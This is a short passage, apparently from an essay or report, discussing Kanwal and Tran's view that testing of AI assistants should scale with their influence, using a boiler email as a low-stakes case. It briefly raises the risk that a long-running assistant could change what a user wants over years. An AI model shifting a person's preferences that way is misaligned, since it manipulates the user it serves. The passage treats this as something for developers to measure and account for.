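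How much of this testing is worthwhile depends on the system, and Kanwal and Tran argue that the requirements should increase with its influence. For a single email about a boiler, the assistant can simply name both tones without recommending one, mention any message from the landlord that the tenant may have missed, and show the draft before sending it. An assistant that talks to the same person every day for years has far more opportunity to change what that person wants, and its developer should be able to show how the person's answers have changed and why.
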